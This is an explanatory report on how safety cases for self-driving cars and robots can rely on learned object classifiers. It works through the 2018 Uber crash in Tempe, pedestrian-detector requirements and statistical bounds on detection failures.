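# How far safety cases for vehicles and robots can rely on learned object classifiers

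## Sensor data, object labels and control actions: what a safety case has to connect

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Regulators and standards bodies ask for safety cases in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control, and developers of self-driving vehicles and mobile robots now write them too. These vehicles and robots pose a particular difficulty because they depend on classifiers, which are trained models that assign sensor data to a category such as pedestrian, vehicle or bicycle. A classifier learns to distinguish pedestrians from signposts through labelled examples rather than written rules, and it is sometimes wrong. How far a safety claim can rely on a classifier depends largely on what the rest of the machine does with its output.

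In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, and officials expect them to enter into force in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (2026). Manufacturers will have to give what Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) calls "structured evidence" that their system poses no unreasonable risk. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that even before these rules, international regulation required a safety argumentation for type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model.

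### Claims, arguments and evidence

Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance*, divide a safety case into three elements. A claim is a statement about a property of the system. Evidence is the material that supports it, such as test results, design documents, operating experience or a formal proof. An argument is the reasoning that links the two. For a car that must not hit pedestrians, a toy version takes three lines:

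- Claim: when driving itself on city streets in daylight, at up to 50 km/h, the car does not hit pedestrians.
- Argument: the car detects anyone in its path while it still has room to stop, and then it brakes.
- Evidence: detection results on recorded and staged scenes, and measured braking distances on wet and dry roads.

A real claim would set an acceptable rate of collisions, since nobody can promise zero. It would also spell out the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is designed to operate. The toy version shortens this to "city streets in daylight, at up to 50 km/h". *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) splits the top-level claim in two. One branch covers safety inside the system's defined operating context, and the other covers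 safety when the system leaves it. If the toy car runs into fog, good detection results from clear days no longer help, and the case needs a separate argument that the car recognises the change and responds acceptably.

The safety case depends mostly on the middle line, the argument. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) separates the safety case as a whole from the argument inside it because test reports do not support the claim until someone shows how each one bears on it. In the toy case, the detection results support the claim only if the test scenes resemble the streets and detecting a person reliably leads to braking.

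### From camera to brakes

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead of a robotaxi. Light from the scene reaches a camera, but most robotaxis also carry other sensors. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), from the robotaxi company Waymo, gives the company's reasons for using three kinds. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, which gives three-dimensional shape. Cameras pick up colours and writing. Radar measures velocity and works through heavy rain, fog or dust.

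An object detector, a trained model that locates and classifies objects in sensor data, then processes the image. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step version in which the model first draws a box, defined by four numbers, around each object and then labels the contents of each box. *MoDitector* (2025) writes the result at time t as a set of boxes, B₁ to B_N. Later stages receive no information about anything in the image that falls outside all N boxes.

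A tracker matches the new box with boxes from earlier frames and estimates where the person is and how fast she is moving. Its database has limited capacity, so it must sometimes merge or drop objects. A prediction module estimates where she will go over the next few seconds. The planner computes a path for the car that avoids her predicted one, and the control software converts the car's path into steering, throttle and brake commands. According to *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), the interfaces between these stages often pass on only selected descriptors, such as position, velocity and distance.

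The detector can make several kinds of error. It can miss our pedestrian, so that later stages that depend on its boxes cannot react to her. It can find her but label her "road sign", and a prediction module that treats signs as stationary will then forecast no movement. It can label her correctly but place her a metre to the left, on the pavement. It can also report a pedestrian where there is only steam from a manhole, a false alarm that may cause hard braking with traffic close behind. Paterson and colleagues describe equivalent errors for traffic signs, where a missed stop sign sends the car into a junction at speed, and an exit-lane sign wrongly placed on the main carriageway can bring it to an abrupt halt among fast traffic. Engineers can trade some of these errors against each other. If they lower the score at which the detector reports an object, it misses fewer people but raises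 more false alarms.

Runs of frames matter more than single frames. Simon Burton, a safety engineer at Bosch, showed how unstable labels can be in the University of York's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018). In his example, a classifier might rate an object 83% likely to be a pedestrian and, in an almost identical next frame, 26% pedestrian and 67% road sign. A tracker can smooth over such flicker up to a point. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. At 30 frames a second, those fourteen frames last a little under half a second. An evaluator therefore needs to report how often misses come in long runs, not only the share of frames in which the detector was right. Misses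 may well come in long runs, since whatever hides a vehicle in one frame is usually still there in the next.

Some current systems do not separate these steps so clearly. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a shift towards end-to-end networks, which developers train as a single piece to turn raw sensor input into steering and acceleration. It reports that Tesla replaced its whole driving stack with one such network in 2024. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a middle course, in which components exchange explicit objects and attributes as well as embeddings, long lists of numbers whose meaning the model develops in training. Waymo keeps the explicit objects partly because they make it possible to check the system's output while the car is driving. This is a company's description of its own product, but the engineering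 point is sound. If a network produces no explicit labels, nobody can measure how often they are wrong, so a safety case has to rely on some other measurement.

### The information gap

Sensors deliver far more data than is needed to specify a control action, and the difference is the information gap. For example, a colour camera with 1920 by 1080 pixels, three 8-bit colour values per pixel and 30 frames a second produces about 1.5 billion bits a second. If the steering and acceleration commands are 12 bits each and are sent 20 times a second, they take 480 bits a second. This single camera therefore produces roughly three million times as much data as the commands contain.

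Raw bit counts overstate the information present, however. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours and successive frames are nearly the same, so most of each frame is predictable from what came before. Some of the remainder is sensor noise, which is unpredictable but carries no information about the road. The commands are predictable too, since a car on a straight road keeps sending almost the same ones. Even if compression shrank the video three-hundredfold, to 5 million bits a second, it would still have about ten thousand times as many bits as the uncompressed commands.

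What happens to the surplus along the way is the subject of a basic result in information theory, the data-processing inequality. Let S be the state of the road that matters, say whether a person is about to enter the lane. Let X be the sensor data, L the label and A the action. If each stage works only from the output of the stage before it, the four form a chain, S → X → L → A, and

I(S; A) ≤ I(S; L) ≤ I(S; X).

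Here I(S; X), the mutual information, is the average number of bits that X reveals about S. In words, processing cannot add information about the world, so later stages cannot recover what a label leaves out. A label drawn from four categories (pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle, other) carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and less if some categories are much more common than others. A child chasing a ball and an adult waiting for a bus both get the label "pedestrian", so a planner that receives nothing else must treat them alike.

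The planner usually does receive something else. Positions and speeds travel alongside the label, and in a design like Waymo's so do the embeddings; whatever takes a route around the label escapes the 2-bit limit. A sequence of labels over several seconds can also carry more than one label does. Nor does the inequality imply that the loss is harmful. I(S; L) equals I(S; X) when the label keeps everything the sensors revealed about S, and for some decisions very little is enough. The useful quantity is the task-relevant information, meaning the part of the sensor data that can change which action is best. (Related mathematics can put a ceiling on how well any controller could perform with a given sensor.)

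### Two opposed inferences

One reassuring conclusion from the gap is that, if a few hundred bits a second are enough to drive the car, few of the distinctions in the image matter for the action, and errors about the rest are often harmless. For example, a car that stops for anything solid in its lane will still stop if it mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist.

The other conclusion is that the network cannot be checked the way ordinary code is. A programmer who writes "if the obstacle is nearer than the stopping distance, brake" can test values on either side of the threshold, and can sometimes prove the rule correct for every input. A vision network's inputs are images with 6.2 million values of 256 levels each. The number of possible images has about 15 million digits, and no one can list the ones that lead to a wrong action. Bloomfield and colleagues make the same objection to methods that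 verify a classifier near chosen images, because engineers cannot predict all the future inputs around which its answer should be stable.

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2020) examines a network that Audi developed to compute, from camera images, the next point and heading for a car to follow. The researchers tried to train a small add-on network to detect traffic in adjacent lanes from the values near the main network's output, but it did little better than chance. They explained that a network with many inputs and few outputs naturally eliminates information unrelated to those outputs. This loss is harmless as long as traffic in the next lane is irrelevant to the next waypoint. When a neighbouring car drifts across the line, however, that traffic becomes relevant, and the network may have discarded information it needed.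 The researchers could not prove the output safe under such conditions.

The other difficulty arose when they attempted a proof. Most combinations of pixel values are images no camera on a road would ever record, and when the researchers' verification allowed all of them, it always found counterexamples among these unrealistic images. Excluding them would require defining real road scenes in terms of pixels, which the researchers judged practically impossible even for a condition as simple as "the road bends strongly to the right". So they trained a second network to recognise the bend, and restricted the proof to internal values within the range seen in training, with a monitor to warn when the car left that range. They could then prove some properties, such as that the main network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, but not that it never suggests going straight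 on. Even the successful proofs depend on the second network recognising every bend, so a safety case that used them would also need evidence that it does.

Most label errors may be harmless even if the harmful ones cannot all be listed, so the two conclusions are compatible. A safety case needs a limit on the harmful errors. Overall accuracy does not provide that limit, because the same error can do very different amounts of harm in different places. In the model of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), a given probability of perception failure leads to more damage on the open road than at an intersection when speed is high, and to less when speed is low.

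### Room to stop

Speed enters the argument through the stopping distance. A car moving at speed v that brakes with constant deceleration a takes a time v/a to stop, at an average speed of v/2, and so covers v²/2a. Before the brakes act it travels a further distance vt, where t is the reaction time of the whole chain from sensor to brakes. The total is

d = vt + v²/2a.

The example car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. It travels about 7 metres before braking and 14 while braking, so it needs about 21 metres to stop. If the detector needs nine extra frames to produce a stable label, at 30 frames a second, the car travels another 4 metres before braking. Doubling the speed doubles the reaction distance and quadruples the braking distance.

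The formula turns the vague requirement that the car must see pedestrians into one that engineers can test, that it must detect anyone in its lane from at least 21 metres away. The operational design domain supplies the formula's values, since it fixes the top speed and the worst road surface. The label hardly matters for a person already standing in the lane, provided the car brakes for any obstacle. But if someone steps off the kerb when the car is 15 metres away, the car cannot stop in time unless it has already slowed, and whether it has may depend on the label and the path predicted from it. A crash, a proof or a fleet's record can therefore bear on a safety case in quite different ways. To assess any of them, we need to ask what would have to be true of the classifier for the safety claim to hold.

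## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: when the object label decided the predicted path

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, KPBS (2019) reported. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's records and published a timeline of the last seconds before the crash. The timeline shows how each label the software assigned affected the path it predicted and, in turn, the car's braking.

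### The last 5.6 seconds

The northbound side of Mill Avenue has two through lanes at this point, with two left-turn lanes beginning to form on their left and a narrow bicycle lane on their right. The car was in the right-hand through lane, doing about 44 mph (71 km/h). Herzberg was walking from the median on the left towards that lane, at a place without a crosswalk. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and lidar 0.4 seconds later. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists how the software labelled her and where it expected her to go:

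| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
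| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path |

The software also had a pedestrian label, which it never applied to her. Still, the sensors reported no faults, and from 5.6 seconds before the crash the software detected an object roughly where she was. "Bicycle" was also not an absurd label for a woman pushing one. The harm came from how the rest of the software used the labels.

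### How a label became a path

Once the software had labelled an object, it assigned it a goal, meaning the movement typical of that kind of object. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, received the goal of travelling along the lane. The software then combined the goal with the object's tracking history, its earlier measured positions, to generate possible paths. Three rules governed the unusual cases:

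- When an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history.
- Objects labelled "other" received no goal. The software treated them as static and ignored them as obstacles unless they were already in the car's path.
- Pedestrians away from a crosswalk received no goal either. The software could still project their path from their measured speed, but only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

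Each time the label switched between "vehicle" and "other", the software therefore treated Herzberg as a new object with no history, standing still in another lane. When a label lasted a few tenths of a second, the software used the goal instead and predicted that she would continue up the left lane like the traffic. Neither prediction had her moving to the right, although successive lidar positions showed that she was.

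At 1.5 seconds before impact, the object was partly in the car's lane, so the software planned to steer around it on the right. That plan made sense for a static object, but Herzberg was walking to the right. Three tenths of a second later, the software labelled her a bicycle in the car's own lane, and the swerve was no longer possible.

Brad Templeton's *New NTSB report is out* (2019), a commentary by a writer on self-driving cars, places most of the technical blame on the discarded history. He thinks it is acceptable for a car not to recognize a pedestrian as long as it tracks her and detects where she is heading. The timeline suggests that the goals assigned to each label also contributed to the error. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had not changed since the previous entry, but the prediction was still wrong because the system assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow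 the lane. Those two predictions used at most 0.3 and 0.1 seconds of history, respectively, so the record does not show whether a longer history would have overcome the assumed goal.

The crosswalk rule has attracted more attention than its role deserves, because it applied only to pedestrians and the software never labelled Herzberg as one. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB's final report, explains that the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not expect them to cross. Some passages in the investigation's documents imply that it could not recognise them there. Templeton corrected his own account on this point.

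### Limits on braking

Even when the software predicted a path correctly, Uber limited how it could brake. Uber capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 g, although police tests showed that the car could average 0.92 g on that road. It also capped jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, at 5 metres per second cubed. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software classed the situation as an emergency and began what Uber called action suppression. For one second it held back braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took control. It did not alert the operator when that second began.

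If the danger remained after the one-second delay, the software braked up to its limits, but only if doing so would avoid the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

Action suppression lasted from 1.2 seconds to 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Much of the car's drop in speed before impact happened because it was slowing gently for a planned right turn at the next junction.

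Volvo had equipped the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could respond to pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered Volvo's system incompatible with Uber's, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its systems switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

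The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the upper limit of the pedestrian function's intended range. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. The factory system would therefore probably have reduced the harm, though it might not have prevented the crash. It also had to recognise a pedestrian or cyclist, so it would have added a second classifier. Some later guards use lidar to check whether anything is in the car's path, without needing to categorise it.

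### When the car could still have stopped

At 44 mph, or v = 19.7 metres a second, a car braking immediately at a = 7 metres per second squared stops in v²/2a, or about 28 metres. The jerk limit j makes the distance longer, because the deceleration takes T = a/j = 1.4 seconds to build up. During that time the car covers vT − jT³/6, about 25 metres, and slows by only 4.9 metres a second. It then travels another 16 metres at full permitted braking, for a total of about 41 metres.

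The NTSB puts the car 350 feet, or 107 metres, from Herzberg at first detection. Working back from the impact with the recorded speeds gives the other distances in this table, which assumes that braking starts at the time shown, from a steady 44 mph:

| Seconds before impact | Distance left | Immediate braking at 7 m/s² | The same with Uber's jerk limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 m | Stops with 79 m to spare | Stops with 66 m to spare |
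| 2.6 | 50 m | Stops with 22 m to spare | Stops with 9 m to spare |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Stops at the last moment, if at all | Hits her at about 30 mph |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Hits her at about 19 mph | Hits her at about 36 mph |

The impact speeds are slightly too high because the car was already slowing for its turn, but they still show how much the jerk limit mattered. At 1.2 seconds before impact, even if the brakes had reached 0.92 g instantly, the car would have needed about 21 of the remaining 22 metres to stop, leaving almost no distance for the brakes to build up force.

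Under Uber's limits, the car could have stopped in time only if it began braking by about 2.2 seconds before impact, when 41 metres remained. The software's last prediction before that point, made at 2.5 seconds, treated Herzberg as a bicycle continuing up the next lane. If the software had recognised the danger any later than 2.2 seconds before impact, stopping would have required more braking than the limits allowed, and the software would have suppressed the brakes for the next second. Unless she moved clear or a swerve became possible in that second, the car could then only sound the alarm and slow gradually. A classification error that lasted a few tenths of a second too long could therefore prevent nearly all of the car's braking.

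### Tracking motion without a label

A much simpler prediction would probably have been enough. When the system first detected Herzberg, she was about 3 metres from the median kerb. Based on the lane widths, the car's lane was roughly 10 to 14 metres from that kerb, and she was near the middle of it when the car hit her. She had therefore covered about 9.5 metres in 5.6 seconds, which is a brisk walking pace of 1.7 metres a second on average.

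If the software had ignored her label and extended her motion in a straight line, it could have predicted the collision 4.2 seconds before impact. By then, lidar had been detecting her for one second, in which she had moved about 1.7 metres to the right. At that speed she would be in the car's lane when the car arrived, and an error of 0.4 metres a second would not have changed that prediction. The car was still about 80 metres away and needed 41 metres to stop, so it could have waited nearly two more seconds for confirmation and still stopped within Uber's limits, without knowing whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else.

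This calculation has the benefit of hindsight because it follows one object whose course is known. A working car has to apply the same rule to everything its sensors report, including false detections. Templeton describes how prototypes often brake for these "ghosts", and a car that responds to all of them is unusable. Uber said it suppressed braking because of false alarms. Its test fleet had driven the crash route about 50,000 times, so one needless emergency stop per hundred trips would have meant about 500 on that route.

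Needless stops also endanger the traffic behind, which may not stop in time. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not attribute those collisions to false alarms.

The risk of false alarms is a strong argument against braking hard on a single doubtful detection. It is a weaker argument against braking early and moderately for something that has moved steadily towards the car's lane for a second or more, since a false detection is less likely to keep up a consistent walking pace. Templeton similarly criticises the software for treating the danger as new 1.2 seconds before impact, although it had been tracking her for over four seconds. Uber's design discarded the tracking history, which held some of the best evidence for telling a real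 person from a false alarm. It then used the one-second suppression period to look for such evidence again, when there was no longer time to act on it.

The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking could be reasonable in a system still under development. It objected to combining that suppression with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, which removed protection when the software had failed to react in time.

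### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, its software kept an object's earlier positions even when the label changed. It could also predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had removed action suppression and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash. It had also raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed, which by the same arithmetic shortens the stopping distance at 44 mph to about 31 metres. Volvo's warning and emergency braking now stayed on, after Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking command should take priority.

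Uber told investigators that removing the suppression had not increased false alarms. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes only from low-speed driving on one short loop. A car at 25 mph can stop in about 9 metres when braking at 7 m/s², so it meets fewer situations that call for an emergency response. The result does not show how often the software would have braked needlessly at 45 mph.

Uber also replayed the crash's sensor data through its September 2018 software. According to the company, the new version correctly labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. The company said the car would then have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact and avoided her. The distances are consistent with this claim, since 88 metres is more than twice what the old limits required.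 But Uber ran this test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied, and the software contained many changes. Because the new version also labelled her correctly, the test does not show whether better tracking would have saved her if the labels had still been wrong.

### The operator and the probable cause

The NTSB attributed the crash first to the operator, who failed to watch the road and the automation because she was looking at her phone. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone, and her records show that it was streaming a television programme. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

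The Board found that Uber contributed to the crash through inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop monitoring a system that usually works. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

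There is substantial evidence that Uber supervised its operators poorly. In late 2017 the company cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, while others, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, yet its supervisors rarely checked the video from the cameras facing the operators. The operator in the crash had driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, installed a camera system that raised an alarm when the operator looked away, and set up a separate safety department.

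Templeton ranks the causes in a similar order, with the operator first and the discarded tracking history sixth. Such rankings concern blame, but a safety case must establish whether each layer of protection would hold when another failed. Uber's design relied on the operator to handle emergencies, so the software's weaknesses were tolerable only while she was watching. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated that a person crossing mid-block would be hard to classify and that the operator might stop paying attention.

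If Uber had tried to justify running the same software without an operator, its safety case would have needed evidence that the software would label someone walking a bicycle across an unmarked stretch of road at night as a pedestrian while the car was still more than 41 metres away. It would also have needed evidence that the label would stay unchanged long enough for the software to measure the person's speed and predict their path.

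## A safety case for a pedestrian detector: what testing the classifier can establish

Engineers can write a condition such as "a stable label at more than 41 metres" as a requirement before they train a detector, then test the detector against it. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) worked through this process in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing in daylight, a simpler situation than the one in Tempe. The team came from the University of York and from Bosch, which makes the stereo camera in the example.

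### From the crossing to the detector

The hazard is that the car fails to stop for someone on the crossing. The team therefore began by requiring the vehicle as a whole to stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. The operational design domain was UK roads in daylight and in variable weather. To keep the example manageable, the team assumed that pedestrians cross only at the crossing, which excludes cases like the Tempe crash. They also assumed that anyone within a metre of the crossing intends to use it, which makes the car stop more often than it needs to.

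The team derived the detector's requirements from this. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify everyone on or close to it. It must not miss a person in more than one frame in five, and it must place each person within 50 centimetres of their true position. It must meet these requirements throughout the operational design domain and despite certain faults, such as a scratched lens. The one-in-five limit reflects the next component in the chain, which ignores changes that last a single frame.

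The 50 metres is meant to be the comfortable stopping distance from 60 km/h when braking removes about 20 km/h each second. But a car braking at that rate stops in three seconds at an average of 30 km/h, so it travels only 25 metres. A distance of 50 metres fits either braking half as hard, or braking at the stated rate after the system takes 1.5 seconds to react. Either assumption would be reasonable, but the safety case has to state which one it makes. Otherwise, a later engineer may rely on the same extra 25 metres to allow for both gentler braking and reaction time.

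The one-in-five limit is also ambiguous. If it is an average over one second of video at 30 frames a second, the detector could miss six frames in a row. The reason for the limit suggests a stricter reading, in which the detector may miss at most one of any five successive frames.

### Checking the data and the trained network

Because the network learns from its training images, the team also wrote requirements for the data. The images must be relevant to UK crossings, complete enough to cover the weather, people, distances and partial views the car will encounter, balanced, and accurately labelled. Each labelled box, for instance, must enclose the whole person and be no more than 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. If a box cut off an outstretched arm, a detector could pass the 50-centimetre test even though its true error was larger.

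The team then trained a network on JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe, and compared the data and the network with the requirements.

| Requirement | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Identify pedestrians from 50 metres | Most pedestrians in the videos are very close to the car |
| Miss a person in at most one frame in five | The team had no processing pipeline with which to test this |
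| Work on UK roads with UK pedestrians | No UK crossings, and nobody with an umbrella or a visible disability |
| Work in all daylight and weather conditions | Some rain and snow, but no fog or sunset; nearly all videos come from one location |
| Work despite component faults | No images that show the effects of faults |

The team reported the network's log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over a range of false-alarm rates. It was 29% for all pedestrians taller than 50 pixels, 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels, and 8% for those between 100 and 200. Distant people look small, so the network probably did worst on the people who matter most for the 50-metre requirement. These rates give little reason to expect the network to meet the one-in-five limit, although they can't be compared with it directly because they average over many detector settings.

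The intended argument starts from this evidence. If the data represent the road and the trained network meets its limits on such data, the detector will find people at 50 metres, and a car with working planning and brakes will then stop. The argument failed at the first step because the data lacked people at the required distance, and the team concluded that a public dataset such as JAAD was not sufficient. This finding is useful because a single accuracy score would not have revealed the gap. However, the data requirements are weaker than the detector requirements. Several include a "sufficient range" of weather or pedestrians but give an assessor no way to tell when the range is sufficient.

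### From one example to a method

The 2020 exercise covered the data and training stages of a five-stage process that also included requirements, verification and deployment. Four of its six authors later helped develop a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). As Paterson and colleagues describe it, AMLAS has much the same five stages, plus an initial one in which engineers establish the component's role, its environment and the hazards it could contribute to. Recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds, supports a safety claim only when combined with that information.

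For each stage, AMLAS also supplies an argument pattern, which is a template of linked claims with blanks for the details of a particular system. Engineers fill in the blanks during development instead of writing the argument afterwards. If verification shows that the network fails in some condition, they revise the robustness requirements and collect more data.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, call the 2020 work's example compelling but note that the work lacked a general way to calculate a detector's limits from a vehicle's. They found the same gap in a safety-case template, which did not connect its sample claim that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles to its sample claim that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them.

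### Why average precision is the wrong measure

Developers usually compare object detectors by average precision. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real. As a detector reports objects it is less certain of, it finds more of the real ones (its recall rises), but its precision tends to fall. Average precision summarises this trade-off in one number and gives every object in every test frame the same weight.

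Two detectors that each miss a pedestrian in 30 frames of a test set, and otherwise give identical results, have the same average precision. One might miss the person only in single frames, at 80 metres, and find them again in the next frame. The other might lose one person for 30 consecutive frames, or one second, beginning at 20 metres.

If each detector is in a car travelling at 40 km/h, with the half-second reaction time and 7 m/s² braking used earlier, the first car travels 0.4 metres during a single missed frame at 80 metres and still has ample distance to stop. Without a miss, the second car would stop in 14 metres, with more than 5 metres to spare. After a one-second miss, it has 9 metres left and hits the person at just over 30 km/h.

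Salay and colleagues' method, the Integration Safety Case for Perception, therefore starts from the crash and works back to the misses that could cause it. For each hazard, engineers describe a driving situation and the pattern of errors that would make it dangerous. The probability of a crash from that cause is then a product of three terms:

P(crash) = P(situation) × P(error pattern | situation) × P(crash | situation and error pattern).

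Only the middle term depends directly on the detector. Engineers divide it further by conditions that make detection harder, such as crowds or rain. They then express it in terms of the error rate in single frames, which they can measure on test data.

In the worked example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h, using a lidar detector that delivers ten frames a second. If the car loses track of the vehicle ahead, it may stop braking and even accelerate into what the software treats as free road. In the worst case, a 0.48-second interruption in braking that begins 19.65 metres away, equivalent to five frames, makes a collision unavoidable. As in the earlier tracker example, the tracker drops the vehicle at the ninth missed frame, so a crash again requires at least 14 misses, or 1.4 seconds.

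The limit also depends on the rest of the car. Salay and colleagues assumed weak emergency braking of 2.86 m/s². With braking of 7 m/s² and everything else unchanged, simple mechanics puts the shortest dangerous interruption at about 0.9 seconds, nearly twice as long. A car with better brakes could therefore meet the same safety claim with a worse detector.

### A small probability that is not small enough

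In tests on recorded city driving, the lidar detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. Allowing for sampling error at 99% confidence raised these rates to 6.7% and 11%. Salay and colleagues then used the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of a number of failures among independent trials, to bound the chance of at least 14 misses in the 55 frames of an approach. The bound was about 1 in 10,000 per approach. Crowded scenes contributed nearly nine-tenths of it, although the detector did slightly better in them, because 67 frames left a wide margin of error. More test data from crowded scenes could therefore lower the bound without any change to the detector.

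Salay and colleagues report a final bound of 2.2 in 10 million on the probability of a crash in each tenth of a second of driving, which is about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one every 125 hours. The true rate should be lower, since the calculation assumes a stopped vehicle at every intersection and counts every run of 14 misses as a crash. Even so, a bound this high could not justify putting a car on the road.

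The calculation can also understate the risk, because it treats each frame's miss as independent of the last. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for unusual vehicles, which a detector may miss in every frame. If one stopped vehicle in 1,000 were missed in every frame, the chance of a dangerous approach would be at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the calculated bound.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how much depends on this assumption. His example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft nears a "No Entry" sign. Aviation guidance sets the acceptable probability of a failure by its severity. The failure here is minor, so the limit is 1 in 1,000 flight hours. An earlier analysis allotted a share of this to the sign detector, and Pai uses that share, which allows the detector to miss at most 2 signs in 10,000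 taxi operations. The detector has 12 images in which to find a sign and confirms the sign if it detects it in at least six, so it fails only if it misses the sign in seven or more.

If misses are independent, a miss rate of 12.4% per image would meet the target exactly, and Pai sets the requirement at 10%. A detector that is wrong in one image out of ten can then be part of a system that fails less than once in 5,000 operations. If instead the detector recognises nine signs out of ten in every image and never recognises the tenth, it still misses 10% of images, but the system fails in one operation out of ten, which is 500 times the target.

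Pai accepts that successive images are not independent, but argues that engineers may still use the binomial model to set the requirement, provided that they do not use it to verify that the system meets it. That is defensible only if they also test the system on whole approaches, because the 10% limit on single images does not guarantee performance over a whole approach. This again raises the question of how many approaches are enough.

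### How many failure-free trials are enough

Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a failure, and each trial has the same failure probability p. The probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −ln 20. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 20 is almost exactly 3, so p ≈ 3/n. To confirm Pai's 2 in 10,000 directly, the aircraft would have to pass 15,000 independent signs without missing one.

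The same rule applies to driving time. With a constant failure rate λ per hour, the chance of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT), and the upper bound is λ = 3/T. Showing a rate below 1 in 10 million per hour therefore takes about 30 million failure-free hours. A thousand cars driving day and night would need nearly three and a half years, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours. Waymo's 200 million autonomous miles come to only about 8 million hours at an average of 25 mph. Some developers try to avoid this much driving by multiplying the failure rates of redundant channels, which requires evidence that the channels fail independently.

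All those hours have to come from the same system. Retraining changes a network's weights, and the new version can fail on images that the old one handled correctly. Engineers can count hours from the old version only after demonstrating that the new one behaves similarly.

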